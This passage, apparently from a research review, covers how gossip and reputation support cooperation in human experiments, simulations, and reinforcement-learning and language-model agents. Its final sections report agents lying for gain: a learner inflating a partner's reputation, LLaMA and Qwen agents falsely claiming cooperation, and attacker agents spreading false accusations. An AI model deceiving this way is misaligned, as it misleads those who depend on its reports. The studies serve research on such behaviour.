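Donors who read three comments distinguished between good and bad recipients more sharply than donors who saw the full record. Sommerfeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to follow others' judgements than to make their own. But the evidence is weak, because each fitted line rests on only six averages, and the slope for the full record could be due to chance. The comments didn't make help more common. For a recipient with an average record, the fitted rate of help was 59% when donors saw the record and 50% when they read one or three comments.

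In later rounds the team replaced the students' comments with its own. When donors read two negative comments and one positive one, 32% helped. This rose to 47% with one of each, and to 71% with two positive and one negative. Donors followed the majority, so a lone liar has little influence if everyone else is honest, but several liars who tell the same story can still mislead donors.

### When gossip contradicts the facts

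A comment can sway even people who already know the facts. The same team had shown this in 2007 with 126 biology students. Donors who saw a recipient's six past decisions helped 62% of the time. In other rounds, donors saw the six decisions along with a comment, supposedly from another player who had seen the same decisions. They helped 75% of the time if the comment was positive and 50% if it was negative. Live Science's *Study*, a news report on the experiment, quotes the team's conclusion that gossip has "a strong manipulative potential".

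In the 2007 results, each additional helpful decision that donors saw in a recipient's record raised the share who helped by about 9 percentage points, so hearing a comment that moved it by 12 or 13 points had roughly the same effect as seeing one and a half more helpful decisions. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* lists the weight people give to gossip and to their own observations as an open question, and this comparison offers an answer for one small game. In the copying model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, by contrast, listeners discard their own opinion whenever they hear another.

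The students in 2007 gave little weight to who was speaking. When the team added a favourable or unfavourable remark about the person who wrote the gossip, it found no clear effect on helping. Samu and Takács's students, who could earn money by slandering rivals, did discount negative messages from players with bad reputations. Perhaps people judge the speaker mainly when they expect lies.

Hess and Hagen (2006), in *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity*, ran four experiments on what makes gossip believable. People believed gossip more when it came from several sources, and even more when those sources were independent. Repetition made gossip more believable only to people who found it fairly uninteresting. This suggests that listeners have some defence against a rumour that many people have copied from one source, if they can tell that it was copied.

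### Whether inaccurate gossip still supports trust

Sommerfeld and colleagues chose the false comments themselves, but Fonseca and Peters (2018), in *Will any gossip do?*, let players in a trust game write whatever they liked. In their version of the game, an investor receives 10 units of money and may send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent by 3 for some trustees and by 6 for others, and the trustee returns as much as he likes. A selfish trustee keeps everything, so an investor who expects this sends nothing.

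The team divided 288 people into groups of 12 that played for 15 rounds, with 72 people in each of the four treatments. Nobody met the same partner twice in a row. Investors could not recognise individual trustees and could learn about a trustee's conduct only from a message about his previous round.

| Treatment | What the next investor learned about the trustee |
|---|---|
| No Message | Nothing |
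| Truth | An accurate summary from the software |
| Gossip | A message from the previous investor |
| Inaccurate | As in Gossip, but with a 50% chance that the message described someone else |

About 20% of the messages that investors wrote contained something false, and 53% of investors wrote at least one such message. A few of these errors were probably slips, but carelessness can explain at most about a third of them. In the Truth treatment, where messages went only to the experimenter, 4% of the details were wrong, compared with 11% to 12% when another investor would read the messages.

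Most of the investors who lied had a purpose. When a trustee had returned no more than a tenth of what he received, 31% of messages made him look worse than he was. For other trustees, the figure was between 10% and 15%. Among investors who admitted lying, 53% said they had exaggerated bad conduct to punish it, 26% had exaggerated good conduct to reward it, 21% had praised everyone to encourage investment, and 16% had misreported conduct to compete with other investors. Some gave more than one reason.

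Despite these lies, trustees in the Gossip treatment returned about twice as large a share as those in No Message, and their share was not detectably smaller than that of trustees in Truth. By the last five rounds, investors in Gossip and Truth also sent similar amounts, more than investors in No Message. Investors in Gossip allowed for lies by at first giving a trustee's reported conduct much less weight than investors in Truth did, although they relied on it more as the game went on. But the trustees don't seem to have noticed this, and behaved as well as if investors had fully believed the reports.

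Misdirected messages did more harm. The correlation between the amount an investor sent and the amount the next investor read about fell from 0.80 in Gossip to 0.35 in Inaccurate. Trustees, who knew about the misdirection, returned less than in Gossip but more than in No Message. After the first five rounds, investors sent less than in Gossip, and Fonseca and Peters could not distinguish the amounts from those in No Message. They write in their abstract that even highly inaccurate gossip increased both trust and trustworthiness, but their detailed results support this only for trustworthiness.

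The Inaccurate treatment closely matches the noise in the copying model, where a coin toss sometimes replaces the report. Half the time, an investor received a report about someone else, which was like tossing a coin weighted by how trustees generally behave. If we leave lies aside, *u* + *v* is therefore about 0.5. Since there was only one retelling, good conduct made about half as much difference to the message the investor received as it would have under faithful gossip.

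A misdirected message still described a real trustee, so investors could learn from it how well trustees behaved in general. Fonseca and Peters suggest that this is one reason such gossip remained useful. Investors could also avoid a trustee they suspected, at little cost, by sending him nothing. Gossip may do less good where people can't refuse to deal with someone.

### What changes when lying pays

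Peters and Fonseca, in *Truth, Lies and Gossip*, gave some investors a reason to lie. They had 320 people play a similar trust game for 20 rounds in groups of 16. Half the investors in each group were red and half were blue. In ten groups, each investor of the colour that earned more in total won an extra 5 Australian dollars, so investors could gain by misleading those of the other colour. In the other ten groups, colour had no effect on payments.

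| Groups | False messages to investors of the same colour | False messages to investors of the other colour |
|---|---|---|
| Without competition | 21% | 19% |
| With competition | 20% | 43% |

Competition doubled the rate of lying, but only towards rivals. This fits Wu and colleagues' prediction that honesty depends on how much the speaker cares about the listener. But competition doesn't explain why one message in five was false even when nobody gained by lying.

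Investors expected rivals to lie. Without competition, they sent 5.2 more tokens out of 10 after reading that a trustee had returned half of the money than after reading that the trustee had returned none. With competition, the difference was 3.4 tokens if the message came from a teammate and 1.7 if it came from a rival. Competition therefore made investors more sceptical even of teammates, who lied no more than they did without it.

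Trustees didn't clearly exploit this scepticism by keeping more of the money. They returned 34% with competition and 37% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and investors sent similar amounts in both conditions. The trustees didn't know that the investors were competing, so they had no particular reason to expect more lies. Those in the Inaccurate treatment, who knew that messages often went astray, behaved worse from the start. Gossip may therefore still support cooperation despite many lies, as long as the people it describes think others believe it.

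Peters and Fonseca also distinguish two kinds of lie. An exaggeration makes a trustworthy person look even better or an untrustworthy one look even worse. A misrepresentation makes a trustworthy person look worse than he was, or an untrustworthy one look better. In a questionnaire after the game, investors explained misrepresentations only as attempts to harm the listener, and exaggerations as attempts to help the listener or to give the trustee what he deserved.

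Without competition, exaggerated reports tied the amount a trustee received next more closely to his conduct than true reports did. After a misrepresentation, better conduct tended to bring him slightly less. A model that counts every false report as an error would therefore overestimate the damage, because some lies strengthened the reward for good conduct.

However, among investors dealing with trustworthy people, those who had read an exaggerated report earned less than those who had read a true one. The team had not planned this part of the analysis, so the difference needs testing in a new experiment. In a follow-up, 81 adults in the United Kingdom imagined playing the game and rated possible messages. They generally expected misrepresentations to harm the listener, and expected the truth, or an exaggeration of bad conduct, to help. These answers support the investors' explanations,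 although the participants did not actually play the game.

### Gossip compared with first-hand information

In *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022) question how much experiments on gossip show. Many of them compare gossip with no information at all, so the gain in cooperation may come from having any kind of reputation rather than from gossip. Players also seldom have a reason to lie. They cite, for example, an experiment by Fehr and Sutter in which 75% of messages were truthful, 7% were untruthful and the rest were unclear.

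The paper's own evidence comes from a computer simulation without human participants. Simulated players meet in random pairs and at first cooperate about half the time. They become more willing to cooperate with someone who has cooperated and less willing with someone who has defected, whether they learn this from experience or gossip. After each encounter, they tell their current partner about their previous one. In some populations players tell the truth, in others they say that everyone defected, and in others they mention only players who actually defected.

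When partners met at random, truthful gossip produced about as much cooperation as first-hand experience alone, while both kinds of negative gossip produced much less. Truthful gossip increased cooperation only if most players were inclined to cooperate from the start. If most were inclined to defect, it reduced cooperation, because players who heard about bad conduct responded by defecting too. When players could choose their partners, cooperation reached 85% to 90% whatever they said about one another.

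The selfish liars in this simulation are more extreme than the people in the experiments, because they condemn everyone and their listeners believe them. Peters and Fonseca's investors lied to rivals in 43% of messages. Some of these lies were praise, and the rivals partly discounted what they read. The simulation shows what could happen if people always slandered one another and nobody became suspicious.

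Experiments with people support the team's doubts that gossip has benefits over accurate information. Fonseca and Peters found no more trust in the Gossip treatment than in the Truth treatment. The fitted lines from the 2008 experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues suggest that, compared with direct observation, gossip improved donors' choice of whom to help but slightly reduced how often they helped. Testori and colleagues, however, describe gossip as having increased cooperation in that experiment.

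### Gossip outside the laboratory

*Gossip and reputation in everyday life* is a ten-day diary study of 309 Dutch adults. It covers ordinary days, whereas players in a laboratory have little to do except play and comment on each other. Participants received four text messages a day asking whether they had talked or heard about an absent person since the last message. If they had, they described the latest occasion.

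They completed 9,923 reports, and 5,284 of them, or 53%, described gossip. At four messages a day, this comes to about two conversations per person. The true number is higher, because people could report only one occasion each time. The study also recorded the following features:

| Feature | Share of gossip |
|---|---|
| Negative | 35.9% |
| Neutral | 31.5% |
| Positive | 32.6% |
| About someone breaking a social norm | 14.8% |
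| Based on first-hand experience | 74.9% |
| Between two people | 73.7% |

The gossip may have been biased even though praise and blame were nearly balanced. If most people behave well, accurate gossip would be mostly positive, so an even split would show a negative slant. The researchers did not check whether the stories were true.

Participants rated the truth of what they heard at 6.4 out of 7 on average, and rated 63% of it as definitely true. They were slightly more doubtful when they thought the speaker's interests conflicted with their own or with those of the person being discussed. Unlike the participants in Hess and Hagen's experiments, they did not believe a story more when they had heard it from several people. Since they already believed nearly everything, hearing it from more people could not increase their belief much.

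Gossip was also associated with changes in how people intended to treat the person discussed. In 335 reports, participants had heard something bearing on the trustworthiness of a person they knew well. The more trustworthy this person sounded, the more willing participants were to help and the less they wanted to avoid the person. Participants also valued the relationship more than their ratings before the study would predict. Indirect reciprocity requires this pattern, but the study measured intentions, not actual help, and participants may have heard better stories about friends they were already coming to like.

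People mostly chose to gossip with those they were close to. On a scale from 0 to 100, they valued their relationship with the other gossiper at 71 and with the person they discussed at 48. They valued people described as breaking a norm about 21 points less than people in other stories. Such choices reduce the risk of retaliation. They may also make speakers more honest, because Peters and Fonseca's investors lied less to teammates than to rivals. However, participants may have left out stories they knew to be false.

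People may also gossip more when they have more to learn. Neuroscience News' *Psst! Have You Heard That Gossip Isn’t All Bad?* describes an experiment in which players talked about others more often when they could observe only a few members of their group. The copying model instead fixes the amount of gossip in advance.

### Putting the measurements into the models

None of these studies estimates *u*, the chance that a good report turns bad, or *v*, the chance that a bad report turns good, but Peters and Fonseca's counts set rough upper limits on both. Investors sent money in about 2,370 of the 3,200 rounds they played. By the team's standard of returning at least a third, trustees were trustworthy in about 1,680 of these rounds and untrustworthy in the other 690. Investors told 341 negative lies and 171 positive ones about these rounds. If every negative lie had concerned a trustworthy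 person and every positive lie an untrustworthy one, *u* would be 341/1,680, or 20%, and *v* would be 171/690, or 25%.

The true rates are lower, because some of these lies were exaggerations, which don't turn good into bad or bad into good. But the limits show that the number of lies is a poor guide to the transmission bias, β. Negative lies were twice as common as positive ones, yet β would be slightly positive at these limits, about 0.1, because there were many more good trustees to lie about than bad ones. β could be positive or negative, depending on how many lies of each kind were exaggerations.

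The limits exclude the other 830 or so rounds, in which investors sent nothing and so learned nothing new about the trustee. In 38% of these rounds, the investor told the next one about a transaction that never happened. The models do not represent these inventions separately, because every report in them starts from an observation.

The best evidence on how often gossip is retold is the diary study's figure for first-hand gossip. If every speaker has a 75% chance of talking from experience and otherwise repeats what someone else said, a story has been told 1.3 times on average by the time it reaches a listener, and fewer than 2% of stories have been told more than three times. In the copying model, by contrast, an opinion may pass through a hundred people before anyone makes a new observation.

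The length of the chain matters a great deal at the error rates found in the laboratory. With *u* at 20% and *v* at 25%, each retelling preserves 55% of the difference between the reputations of good and bad people. After ten retellings, less than 1% would be left, but with chains as short as those in the diaries, about 48% would survive on average. If observers judged people only by whether they helped, people would then gain by helping as long as the benefit was more than about 2.1 times the cost. This calculation assumes that friends lie to each other as often as anonymous players do, but friends may be more honest.

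Short chains keep gossip more accurate but may not produce much agreement. In the worked case with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, people in a group of 100 each had to copy about 1,200 opinions between observations, or about 33 if they consulted a single source. At the two conversations a day recorded in the diaries, 1,200 opinions would take more than a year and a half, and 33 would take a little over two weeks. Even if people gossip ten times as often as the diaries suggest, 1,200 would take about two months. So if gossip creates agreement in daily life, it probably does so mainly through a few sources that many people consult, or by adding to what people have seen together.

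The gossip duration, τ, is harder to measure because it depends on how often people make new observations as well as how often they talk. The experiments don't help measure it, since their rules fix when players observe and when they write. Players also never had to repeat another player's story. Those in Sommerfeld and colleagues' game wrote about records they had read, and investors wrote about trustees they had just dealt with. These games therefore cannot show whether a second speaker would soften a lie, exaggerate it or leave it out.

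## Whether the results hold in local networks and among artificial agents

The copying model lets anyone adopt anyone else's opinion, but in daily life people talk mostly to a few friends, relatives and colleagues. Majewski and Giardini (2024), in *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks*, cite research in organisations that found gossip in only 1% of possible combinations of speaker, listener and subject. Recent studies simulate gossip on sparse networks like these, or replace the fixed strategies of earlier models with software that learns or that reasons in words. Most test how far honest reports need to travel, and only some let agents distort what they pass on.

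### Late news and separate clusters

Suppose Leo has just cheated someone in a population of 100. If each person who knows tells one randomly chosen person per round, the whole population knows after about eleven rounds. If people stand in a ring and talk only to their two neighbours, the news reaches just two more people per round and takes 50 rounds to reach everyone. Until then, Leo can cheat anyone who has not heard, even if every report is true.

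Local gossip may also leave different groups with different opinions. Suppose a population consists of two clusters that never talk to each other, and 60% of people think well of Bob. If everyone copies opinions faithfully for long enough, the members of each cluster will come to agree about Bob, but there is a 48% chance that the two clusters will reach opposite opinions.

A little contact between the clusters changes this greatly. The next table uses the copying model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, extended to two clusters of 50 people. It shows how much of the original disagreement remains after 100 rounds of faithful gossip, depending on how often people copy someone from the other cluster.

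| Chance of copying someone from the other cluster | Disagreement left within a cluster | Disagreement left between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 100% |
| 1% | 34% | 54% |
| 10% | 37% | 38% |
| 50% (no separate clusters) | 37% | 37% |

If people copy an outsider's view one time in ten, clustering has little effect. Opposite views last only when people in different clusters seldom talk to each other, or when they hear outsiders but don't believe them.

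Cooperation can survive even when gossip never passes between groups, provided everyone interacts equally often with everyone else. Under Stern Judging with error rates of 0.02, it survives with at most three such groups when the benefit is twice the cost, and at most eight when the benefit is five times the cost. With eight groups, however, discriminators refuse to help each other nearly half the time.

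### A trust game on real networks

Majewski and Giardini simulated 16 to 36 agents on networks of friendship and dislike that researchers had recorded among real people. The agents played a trust game in which the amount sent to the trustee tripled. Cooperators trusted strangers but refused partners whose reputation fell below a threshold. Defectors cheated, but under one set of rules they cooperated for a while first. No agent changed type during a run.

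Each agent kept a private score for every partner, raising it by 0.1 after cooperation and lowering it by 0.1 after defection. It stored what it heard from others separately and combined the two when choosing how to act. A typical run had 1,000 conversations and ten rounds of the game.

In one version, everyone knew the average of all agents' experiences with each player. In the other, gossip passed from neighbour to neighbour, and agents decided whether to repeat a report based on whether it was negative and who liked whom among the speaker, the listener and the person discussed. The team based the rules for the 36 possible situations on earlier research about when people gossip.

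| Outcome | Full information | Local gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which cooperators ended richer than defectors | 43% | 31% |
| Cooperators' average resources | Baseline | About 0.5 units higher |
| Defectors' average resources | Baseline | About 8 units higher |

Cooperators suffered because they often met defectors whose conduct they had not heard about. They trusted strangers, so they sent these defectors resources, which also raised total resources. If Alice sends Leo 1 unit, he receives 3 and the total rises by 2, whether or not he returns any of it. Total resources therefore measure how much people trusted each other, but don't show whether that trust was wise. Defectors gained about 16 times as much from local gossip as cooperators did.

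The rules about what to repeat mattered less than the lack of full information. When agents passed reports along the network without these rules, cooperators fared about as well as with selective gossip. Majewski and Giardini call the selective version "noisy gossip", but its agents never mishear, and they either report their own experience correctly or say nothing. The simulation therefore tests how far honest reports spread.

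Choosing partners helped cooperators, as it did in Giardini and Vilone's bipartite network model. After each round, agents could drop the partner who had treated them worst and connect to the agent with the best reputation in gossip. Cooperators did better this way than on fixed networks, and much better than with random partners. But agents could not refuse a connection, so cooperators may simply have passed defectors on to each other.

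The team also warns that close-knit groups tend to reinforce what their members already think. But its results concern how resources were distributed, and do not show clusters settling on opposite views. They also do not show whether defectors would take over if agents copied whoever did best, because each agent kept the same type throughout.

### Learning agents that report honestly

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts without a strategy, tries different actions and gradually comes to favour those that bring more reward. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, let such agents form opinions of one another on a scale from −1 to 1. When Alice sees Bob behave well or badly, she updates her opinion to

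α × old opinion + (1 − α) × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 for good conduct and −1 for bad, and α is the weight she gives to her old opinion. She then replaces the result with the average opinion of Bob among all agents within a set distance of her, including her own opinion but not Bob's. This distance is the broadcast radius.

Suppose Alice rates Bob at 0.8, Charlie rates him at 0.5 and Dana rates him at −0.4. If all three are within range of each other, they end up rating him at 0.3. If Dana is out of range of the other two, Alice and Charlie end up at 0.65 while Dana stays at −0.4. Agents report their opinions truthfully, so Wu and Silva's experiments test the reach of gossip, not its accuracy.

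In the first game, 15 agents sat at three tables of five and played a Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone at their table, changing tables at random each round. Agents without reputations learned to defect. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether the broadcast radius was 5, 10 or unlimited. Wu and Silva suggest that the radius mattered little because agents saw four others in every round and soon knew most of the population first-hand. This comparison did not include a radius of zero, so it does not show whether gossip added anything to direct observation.

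Radius had a clearer effect in Harvest, a game in which ten agents move around a grid and collect apples. Apples grow back faster where more remain, and not at all where none are left. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play.

| Condition | Apples collected per agent | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| No reputation | About 50 | Agents exhausted the apples early |
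| Reputation, no sharing of opinions | Above 110 | Timing of the harvest varied widely between runs |
| Opinions shared within a radius of 5 | Above 110 | More consistent, and about as equal as with no sharing |
| Opinions shared with everyone | Highest | Apples lasted longest, but agents shared them less equally |

When agents shared opinions with everyone, they aimed the beam more accurately at those with bad reputations. Wu and Silva suggest that this may also explain the inequality, because an agent with a bad reputation could not go anywhere that others didn't know about it. A false report shared this widely could leave an innocent agent in the same position.

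Unlike players in the earlier models, these agents have their reputation added directly to their reward, which gives them another reason to behave well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a persistent cooperator among cooperators gets a payoff of 2 plus 1 for its reputation. A lone persistent defector gets 3 minus 1, so it does worse even if everyone always cooperates with it. The reputation used in the reward is averaged over the whole population, whatever the broadcast radius, so reputations are not fully private even in the condition without sharing. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether gossip alone can sustain indirect reciprocity.

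Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave out this extra reward. Their agents use only what they earn in the game to learn how to act, how to judge others and how much weight to give gossip. In a donation game with a benefit of 0.5 and a cost of 0.3, ten agents shared their opinions honestly with their neighbours on a network with a few well-connected hubs. They learned to cooperate 72.6% of the time.

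| Agents | Average number of links between two agents | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 72.6% |
| 30 | 2.4 to 2.6 | 39.8% |
| 60 | 2.9 to 3.1 | 33.6% |

The team suspects that cooperation fell in larger networks because gossip took longer to spread. But it trained all three populations for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may have needed more time to learn. Longer gossip chains would do more harm if reports were also unreliable. At the highest error rates that fit Peters and Fonseca's data, a report would keep only about 17% of its information after three retellings.

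The agents also learned rules very different from the usual norms. When everyone was connected to everyone else, agents lowered a partner's score after it cooperated and raised it after it defected, and then cooperated with partners who had high scores. Two such agents alternate between cooperating with each other and defecting. Reputation helps these agents take turns, but it does not punish defection. In the team's example, a player who defects out of turn earns 0.5 and then loses 0.3, for the same two-round total of 0.2 as a player who keeps to the pattern.

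### Language-model agents and honest gossip

Agents built on large language models have already learned from human text what praise and blame mean. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, gave 20 such agents a system called RepuNet. Each agent wrote a short assessment of every partner, with a score from −1 to 1, and used it to decide whom to deal with again. Agents who were pleased or displeased with a partner could tell another agent. The researchers instructed half the agents to be self-interested and half to be cooperative.

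The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and played three games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which a trustee could break an agreement on how to divide the proceeds. The next table gives the share of cooperative choices at the end, averaged over five runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
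| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

When agents already kept their own record of how partners behaved, gossip raised cooperation by only two to four percentage points, which could be due to chance. The full system also raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with two other models, from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

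Ren and colleagues found that about 90% of gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, and contrasted this with people's preference for negative gossip. The agents may not have slanted their reports, since 85% of them joined the programme and accurate gossip would also have been mostly positive. In RepuNet, listeners rate how credible each report is, taking the speaker's reputation into account, but the experiments include no condition with deliberately false gossip. The team's finding that "dishonesty" destroyed networks refers to trustees who broke agreements, not to false reports.

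Gossip mattered much more in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), because agents in its main game never met the same partner twice and saw only their own encounters. In each round, a donor could pay 1 to give a recipient 5. The recipient then sent the whole population a message about the donor in one of five tones, including praise, criticism and mocking. The agents were told to maximise their own long-term reward, and the game had no fixed end.

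The team tested eight models released in 2024 and 2025. To test whether the wording of gossip mattered, it also replaced each message with a 0 or a 1. In one version, the team told agents that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. In the other, it didn't explain the digits.

| Model | No gossip | Free-form messages | Digits with a known meaning | Digits without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% |
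| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% |

Zhu and colleagues have stronger evidence that agents need to know what a signal means than for their broader conclusion that digits cannot fully replace free-form gossip. Cooperation among o4-mini agents fell from 99% to 20% when they didn't know what the signal meant, and one donor reasoned that a signal nobody could interpret would bring it no future help. When agents knew the meaning, four models did at least as well with digits as with messages. The other four did worse, but none of these drops was large compared with the variation between the five runs.

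Results also depended on the game and the instructions, so a model's cooperation rate in one setting is a poor guide to its behavior in others. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation with gossip ranged from 17% for LLaMA 4 Maverick to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode. In a simulated market with customer reviews, gossip raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% among DeepSeek's reasoning agents, but only from 0% to 13% among GPT-4o Mini agents. Without the step in which agents reflect on their experience, cooperation in the donation game fell to zero for Kimi and Qwen but rose to 98% for Gemini.

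### When artificial agents misreport

Majewski and Giardini, Wu and Silva, and Ren and colleagues test only how far honest reports spread. Three other studies from 2026 each let agents distort reports in a different way.

In a preliminary test, Song and colleagues used the same donation game, with ten agents on a network with hubs, but let the agents manipulate the opinions they shared with their neighbours. Cooperation fell from 72.6% to 47%. Of the three tests, only this one allows a false opinion to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

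The drop is large, but other changes to the same set-up had similarly large effects. Agents normally start with neutral opinions of one another. Cooperation reached only 48% when they started with random opinions, and 38% when everyone started with the best possible opinion of everyone else. The team thinks that agents in the last case lost the contrast between good and bad reputations, much as universal praise in the copying model eventually hides defectors. A false report is also hard to define when agents lower a partner's score for cooperating. The test shows that these agents cooperate less when they can manipulate opinions, but not whether listeners came to believe anything false about anyone's conduct.

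Song and colleagues propose two remedies but have not yet tested them. Agents could learn to discount false messages by training against liars, or they could keep a trust score for each neighbour and update it by comparing the neighbour's gossip with what they later see. The trust score resembles the separate reputation for gossip in the simulation by Testori and colleagues, and it has the same weakness, because a neighbour who is usually accurate can still lie when it matters.

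*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can learn to slant its reports for gain. A learning agent played a donation game with two others that followed fixed rules. The first always defected, and the second gave more when both its own reputation and its partner's were high. The learner could therefore profit by inflating the second agent's reputation, and it learned to do so without being told to lie. It earned 99% of what full cooperation would have brought.

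When each pair met only once, the figure fell to 79%, and the learner began to give the same report whatever it saw. Flattery helped the learner mainly because it would meet the flattered partner again. In the model of Wu, Számadó and colleagues, by contrast, the speaker cares how two other people fare with each other. The other two players cannot learn to distrust the reports, so Lin and colleagues do not show how listeners would respond.

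Zhu and colleagues found that agents made false reports even when not encouraged to. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor for defecting when the donor had helped. The team then added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared public messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept defecting. However, this comparison of earnings does not show whether the attackers made the regular agents cooperate less.

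In a third test, donors could also announce what they had done, truthfully or not, while recipients still sent their own reports. The next table compares cooperation in this version and in the main game.

| Model | Cooperation in the main game | Cooperation with self-reports | Self-reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
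| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |

The team concludes that gossip still promotes cooperation for most models, and it did for five of the eight. For the other three, cooperation collapsed when donors could describe their own conduct. LLaMA agents cooperated in 15% of rounds and told the truth in 15%, as they would if they always claimed to have cooperated, a claim that would give other agents no information. One Qwen agent expected the recipient to contradict its lie but reasoned that others would not know whom to believe, since neither had a record yet. The students in Samu and Takács's experiment faced the same problem when a second report contradicted the first.

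The collapse may reflect the limits of these particular models, since agents that defected and lied also ended up earning less. Newer models may predict this, as DeepSeek's reasoning agents and o4-mini did. But models with this ability can also work out when honesty would not benefit them. DeepSeek's reasoning agents cooperated fully when future rewards counted almost as much as present ones, but never when each round's rewards counted only a tenth as much as the previous round's. Zhu and colleagues tested self-reports only in the first case, where cooperation and honesty were both in the agents' interest.

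The set-up also made lies easy to expose. Everyone received every message, and the recipient of each decision reported on it directly, so reports were not passed from agent to agent. In the main game each agent acted as donor only about four times, so false reports had little time to build up. In a larger network where agents hear only from their neighbours, a report that contradicts a lie might arrive late or not at all.
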